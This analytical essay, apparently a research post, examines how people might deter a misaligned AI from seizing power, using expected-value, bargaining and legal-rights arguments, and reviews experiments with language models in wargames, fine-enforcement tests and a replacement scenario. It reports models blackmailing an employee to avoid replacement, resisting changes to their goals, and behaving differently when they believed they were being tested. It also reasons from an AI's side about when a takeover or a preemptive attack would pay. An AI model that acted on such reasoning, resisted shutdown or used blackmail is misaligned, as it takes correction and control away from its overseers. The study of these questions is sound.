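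A threat to use a weapon that harms people this much is also doubtful. Suppose an option would kill 10% of the population and have a 20% chance of stopping the AI. If the AI would otherwise kill everyone, using the option cuts expected deaths from 100% to 82%, so a government would have good reason to use it. If the government is unsure whether the AI would kill everyone or nobody, it should use the option only if it is more than about 36% confident that the AI would kill everyone. Gray worried that the Soviet reply would deter an American president. Here, the damage from the attack itself could deter the government, even if the AI never replied.

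An AI that understood this might try to win in a way that left people with a lot to lose. If it took control of governments but kept the electricity on and the shops full, people might never agree that it was time to destroy their own power grid. A threat of last resort is therefore much less believable against an AI that plans to take power gradually than against one that plans to kill everyone.

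### Bargains with an opponent that keeps getting stronger

If q is likely to be low, deterrence depends more on making compliance attractive. Goldstein approaches this through the bargaining model of war. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes this model as having replaced the older view that states fight simply to win. War destroys things both sides want, so there should usually be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. If they fight anyway, something has prevented them from finding such a division or from trusting each other to keep to it.

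Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war against humanity, and the war would destroy 20% of the world's resources. Fighting is then worth 24% of the original resources to the AI (0.3 × 0.8) and 56% to humanity (0.7 × 0.8), so any peaceful division that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is better for both. In the compliance model, people can therefore make s larger than the value of defecting and still do better than they would by fighting.

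People and an AI may fail to reach a bargain because they disagree about who would win a war. If the AI puts its own chance at 50% and people put theirs at 90%, then after allowing for what the war would destroy, the AI expects 40% from fighting and people expect 72%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no division can give both sides what they expect from fighting. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and multiple-choice test scores are of little use in predicting who would win one. He also thinks many people will see AIs as docile tools, put the chance of human victory at 100% and see no reason to bargain. The AI's mistakes also matter for deterrence, because even a good defence will not stop an AI from attacking if it wrongly thinks it can win.

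Even with perfect information, the two sides might not be able to trust a bargain. AI systems keep improving, so an AI that accepts a small share today could demand more later. If its chance of winning rose from 30% to 70%, it could then expect 56% from fighting, leaving people at most 44% in a bargain. People could expect 56% from fighting now, so they would have a reason to attack first, ignoring whatever they enjoyed in the meantime. Goldstein compares this with Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He thinks sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous because people can adjust a bargain more easily when power shifts gradually.

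Compromise between people and an AI is difficult when the concession itself determines who will have more bargaining power in the next round. If the AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes less powerful, and people can use the switch to demand more. Giving the AI a right to improve itself makes it stronger and people less secure.

Goldstein fears that fighting would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies have often spared each other's cities or avoided certain weapons because each could answer in kind, but an AI with no cities would have nothing to lose from breaking such a rule. He suggests designating comparable targets, for example by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a cluster of the AI's computers. He takes this idea from the physicist Leo Szilard. More radically, people could give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. That would give the systems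 more reason to comply and give people a target away from their own cities. It might not work for long, since an AI could keep copies elsewhere, and the territory would give it a base from which to grow stronger.

### Legal rights as a reason to comply

Salib and Goldstein propose a more gradual way to raise s. They want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. An AI might sell a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Their proposal concerns AIs of moderate power, roughly at human level but with a wide margin on either side, that would have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal by fighting.

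They argue that without such rights both sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better if both stayed peaceful, but each has a reason to disable the other whatever the other does. The owner of a misaligned AI wants to delete or retrain it, the AI resists, its resistance makes people more determined, and the conflict escalates. As a sign that this has started, they cite evaluations in which existing AI models resisted attempts to change their goals.

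Salib and Goldstein reject a legal right not to be shut down as a solution on its own. People lose what the AI gains from it, so they would be constantly tempted to withdraw it as AI became more capable, and the AI would know this. Trade is different because both sides gain from each exchange. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. But courts can enforce millions of small contracts, and the prospect of more of them gives each side a reason to keep the other around.

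The compliance model shows how much this depends on trust. Suppose each year of trade is worth 0.02 to an AI that would gain an expected 0.36 by defecting. If it thinks trade has a 95% chance of continuing each year, the expected total value of trade is 0.4, so it complies. At 80%, the total is only 0.1, so it defects.

Property would also make milder punishments possible. A court can fine an AI for a small offence only if the AI owns something, and an AI that expects to keep most of its property has a reason to pay the fine. Salib and Goldstein think AIs must have these basic rights before the law can impose enforceable duties on them, but they describe many ways a catastrophic conflict could still happen even if AIs had these rights.

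The proposal is weakest on what people would have to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage. Even if AIs became better than people at every task, an AI's time might be so valuable elsewhere that it would pay a person to do some of the work. This shows that an AI could gain more from trading with people than from leaving them alone, but not that trade is better than taking their land and power stations to run more AIs. To be deterred from doing that, an AI would still have to fear losing a war, so rights can't replace defences. Rights could even raise p, because an AI that can earn money can buy more computers.

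But the proposal addresses a problem that military planners tend to ignore. If people intend to delete every misaligned AI they find, they should not expect any threat to deter one that knows it is misaligned. They might reasonably accept this for weak systems, which can do little about it. For a system with a real chance of success, they would be relying entirely on p and q.

### Denial that leaves a compliant AI alone

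Lowering p is attractive because it requires less knowledge of the AI's goals, and it protects people even if deterrence fails. But some ways of lowering p also lower s. A government that can delete every copy of an AI whenever it likes can stop a rebellion, but it can also delete an AI that has done nothing wrong.

Suppose an AI values defecting at 0.3 and complying at 0.4, so it complies. The government then announces that within a year it will have a system that can delete every copy of the AI. Once the system is ready, defecting will be worth only 0.05. But the AI now thinks there is a 50% chance that people will use the system on it even if it complies, so the value of complying falls to 0.2. It would still comply once the system is ready, but defecting is worth 0.3 until then, so it has a reason to act during the year.

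The same preemption problem arises in nuclear crises, where each side's fear of attack can increase the other's. If people expected the AI to act before the deadline, they would have a reason to shut it down immediately. If binding rules convinced the AI that the chance of unprovoked deletion was only 20%, complying would be worth 0.32, and it would comply throughout the year. A government could instead build the system secretly, but if an AI discovered it, the AI would have good reason to expect the worst. It would be safer to have such a system in place before any AI had much chance of success.

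| Measure | Effect on the AI's chance of success | Effect on the value of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting power grids, laboratories and software | Lower | Little or none |
| Being able to delete every copy at will | Lower | Lower, unless rules limit its use |
| Capping improvements in AI abilities | Lower in future | Lower for an AI that wants to improve itself |
| Giving AIs contract and property rights | Possibly higher, as they gain resources | Higher |

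Protecting the things an AI might attack has the fewest drawbacks. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* contrasts this with trying to confine an AI where it runs, and notes that successful protection would also work against a criminal, a hostile state or a company that used AI to seize power. When a power station's operators repair its software, an AI that never attacks the station loses nothing. Hardened silos have the same advantage in a nuclear crisis. But protection against AI is hard to achieve, as the essay's title acknowledges, and a superintelligent attacker needs to find only one gap.

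Goldstein also suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to act together. This lowers p without singling out any system for deletion. It also reduces the problem of copies, because people are more likely to be able to identify and stop one type while relying on the others.

Preparing hospitals and power companies to work offline for a month could help in two ways. An AI would find them harder to disrupt, and a government would have less to fear from ordering an internet shutdown, which would make its threat to order one more believable. Gray made the same argument for shelters, but it is more convincing here because keeping a hospital running without a network is much easier than protecting a city from hundreds of nuclear warheads. People would also lose less by turning off an AI that had behaved well, so they would still need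 to give it some reason to think they would not.

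## How AI models have behaved under threat in experiments

Nobody has measured how a real AI system acting for itself would weigh defecting against complying. The closest evidence comes from experiments on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers have had models play national leaders in nuclear crises, threatened them with fines, taken down their posts and told them they were about to be replaced. Threats often failed to restrain the models and sometimes made them behave worse, but the experimental setups explain much of this.

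### Nuclear crises between models

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested agents built on five language models in an early wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. Later studies made the threats explicit, repeated the questions many more times and varied the setting.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. (He works at King's College London and is not the Keith Payne who wrote with Gray.) Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete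 surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| What one side did | Cases | Opponent then de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear-level action, from signalling upwards | 268 | 25% |
| Threat of the form "if you do this, we will do that" | 285 | 27% |
| Limited nuclear use or any higher option | 28 | 14% |

Payne gives 18% for the last row in his text, but his table shows 4 of 28 cases, or 14%. After the other 73% of conditional threats, the opponent carried on at the same level or escalated. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The most accommodating action any model took was returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

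These percentages don't show whether threats helped, because there is no figure for how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. If they did so 15% of the time, threats worked fairly well, but if they did so 40% of the time, threats backfired. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often failed to act on them, so the 27% mostly reflects how opponents responded to a state with a reputation for bluffing.

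The scoring is a bigger problem because the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score. A side could therefore launch an all-out attack and win before its opponent had a turn to retaliate. This means the game barely tests Jervis's theory, which assumes that retaliation is unavoidable and ruinous. The models' refusal to concede is also less surprising because conceding lost them territory.

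The instructions also encouraged attack. In one scenario, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitation meant annihilation. A leader who believed this should attack, according to the earlier first-strike calculation.

Deadlines had the clearest effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. The highest action it took in each game also rose, from a median of moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to a median between threatening cities and giving a final warning. The deterrence formula predicts this change for an attacker that expects to lose by waiting. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

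The game included a crude form of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks, both of which ended the game immediately.

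Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, while King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95% as threats of nuclear strikes. Payne's category starts at limited nuclear use but includes two more severe options that are only threats, so actual use may have occurred in somewhat fewer games.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that nuclear use was much rarer in single decisions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers. Most of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

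A model that looks restrained in a single answer can still be dangerous in a long crisis, because small risks add up over many choices. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include nuclear use at least once.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result at Lawrence Livermore, another American nuclear weapons laboratory. The models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

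That instruction raised V, the value of the prize in the earlier formula. If the result holds up, some of the aggression in these games comes from the goals researchers assign. But League and Dawson played only a few runs of each version, and they acknowledge that the freedom to describe moves may explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

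### Fines and removed posts

Fines are closer to the penalties that AI models might encounter at work. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a printer toner supplier. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. They varied the wording of the rule and the information about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times.

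| Fine | Chance of an audit, as described to the model | Obeying is cheaper if the chance of a fine exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | Unlikely | Never cheaper |
| $4,800 | Possible | 50% |
| $7,200 | Likely | 33% |

When the rule was a firm command and the prompt mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. Adding the small fine cut its compliance to 34%, and the large fine brought it back to 100%. Adding the small fine to a more neutrally worded rule also made half of the models less compliant.

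Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. A simpler explanation is that the small-fine prompt may have lowered the model's estimate of q. A model given no information about enforcement may assume that breaking the law is risky, but the small-fine prompt describes an audit as unlikely. When the researchers added that another company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92%.

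Deadlines mattered here too. With the neutral wording and the small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models when an employee said the purchase was urgent. A threat that works in a test without time pressure may therefore fail when the model is told a task is urgent.

Punishment appears to have failed more badly in *MemeEconomy* (2026). Its agents chose posts to earn karma, a score that fell when a post was removed. They picked harmful content 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. In a tournament between ten agents, nine would have earned more karma without their harmful picks.

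But agents that post more harmful content also have more posts removed, so they account for more of the choices made after a removal. Suppose one agent picks harmful content at a constant rate of 90% and another at a constant 20%, and moderators remove 30% of harmful posts. The combined rate of harmful choices would be about 77% after a removal and 51% otherwise, even though punishment had no effect on either agent. So while the figures are good evidence that removal didn't stop the agents, they are weak evidence that it made them choose harmful content more often.

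In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the agents barely responded to punishment. The 2026 experiment copied a game in which players contribute tokens and can punish one another. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but lowered the agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next. The agents may not have been adjusting to what happened to them, in which case no penalty of this kind would have deterred them.

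### The threat of being replaced

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested threats against the models themselves. It gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional company that was about to replace them. The models could blackmail an employee, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goals and the company's, the blackmail rate fell to zero for nearly every model. Some models also blackmailed the employee when the replacement model shared their goals.

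*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey experiment, used a summary of the study. According to that summary, models from every major developer tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm, but Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments.

The company planned to replace the model however well it behaved, which is the situation Salib and Goldstein warned about. The study does not test a threat to replace a model only if it misbehaves, so it does not show that threats of replacement can't deter an AI.

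### Whether the models had anything to lose

A model playing a head of state loses nothing if the country's cities are destroyed, and in the purchasing experiment the company, not the model, would have paid the fine. These results can help predict what advice a model would give a government or business, but they are much less useful for predicting how it would respond to a threat against something it valued itself. Anthropic's study comes closer to testing that, although a model may resist replacement because its training data includes many stories in which machines do so.

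The models' choices also change with details that should not matter much. When Jensen and colleagues repeated the same escalation question with the options in shuffled order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often after reading that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

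Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In one version of Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7% of the runs in which it stated that it was being tested. In a wargame, recognising the test could instead make a model more willing to escalate, as may have happened with the human players in Proud Prophet. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat to make it look less like a test, which seems sensible, but a model may still have noticed.

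### Comparing punishment with denial

None of these experiments directly compares punishment with denial. In the purchasing experiment, breaking the rule always saved money, and the fine rose with the chance of an audit. In Payne's game, a single escalatory move could improve a side's chance of winning, damage its opponent and signal that it would do more. A better experiment would vary the chance of success, the chance of punishment and the size of the penalty separately.

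In the example below, a successful attack is worth 100 points to the model and holding back is worth 40. If the model attacks, it loses the penalty points whether or not the attack succeeds.

| Condition (invented) | Chance of success | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Expected value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 80% | 0% | 0 | 80 |
| Denial | 20% | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| Likely, mild punishment | 80% | 60% | 100 | 20 |
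| Unlikely, severe punishment | 80% | 6% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Denial and severe punishment | 20% | 6% | 1,000 | −40 |

A model that cared only about its average score would attack only when there was no threat. The useful comparison is between the three conditions in which attacking is worth 20. If the model attacks less often under denial than under either form of punishment, denial deters it better for the same reduction in expected value. If it ignores the 6% risk but responds to the 60% risk, it is discounting unlikely punishments, and a severe threat that might be a bluff would be less likely to deter it.

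Every prompt should state all three numbers, even when they are zero, so that mentioning a penalty does not itself affect the comparison. Reliably detecting a difference between attack rates of 40% and 50% would take nearly 400 independent runs of each condition, or about 2,000 in total. These runs should cover many scenarios and several models, because repeating one scenario 400 times would also repeat any bias in its wording.

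The researchers should then lower the value of holding back from 40 to zero, while keeping the threats and defences the same. Attacking would become worthwhile in all three conditions where it is worth 20. This would test whether a model responds to better treatment for complying as well as to threats.

Points in a game may still have little influence on a model. A second version could use a simulated workplace like Anthropic's, with three groups of models. The company would replace every model in the first group whatever it did, replace models in the second only if they misbehaved, and replace none in the third. Within each group, the researchers would also vary how likely misbehaviour was to succeed. If the second group behaved better than the third, the threat would have deterred them.
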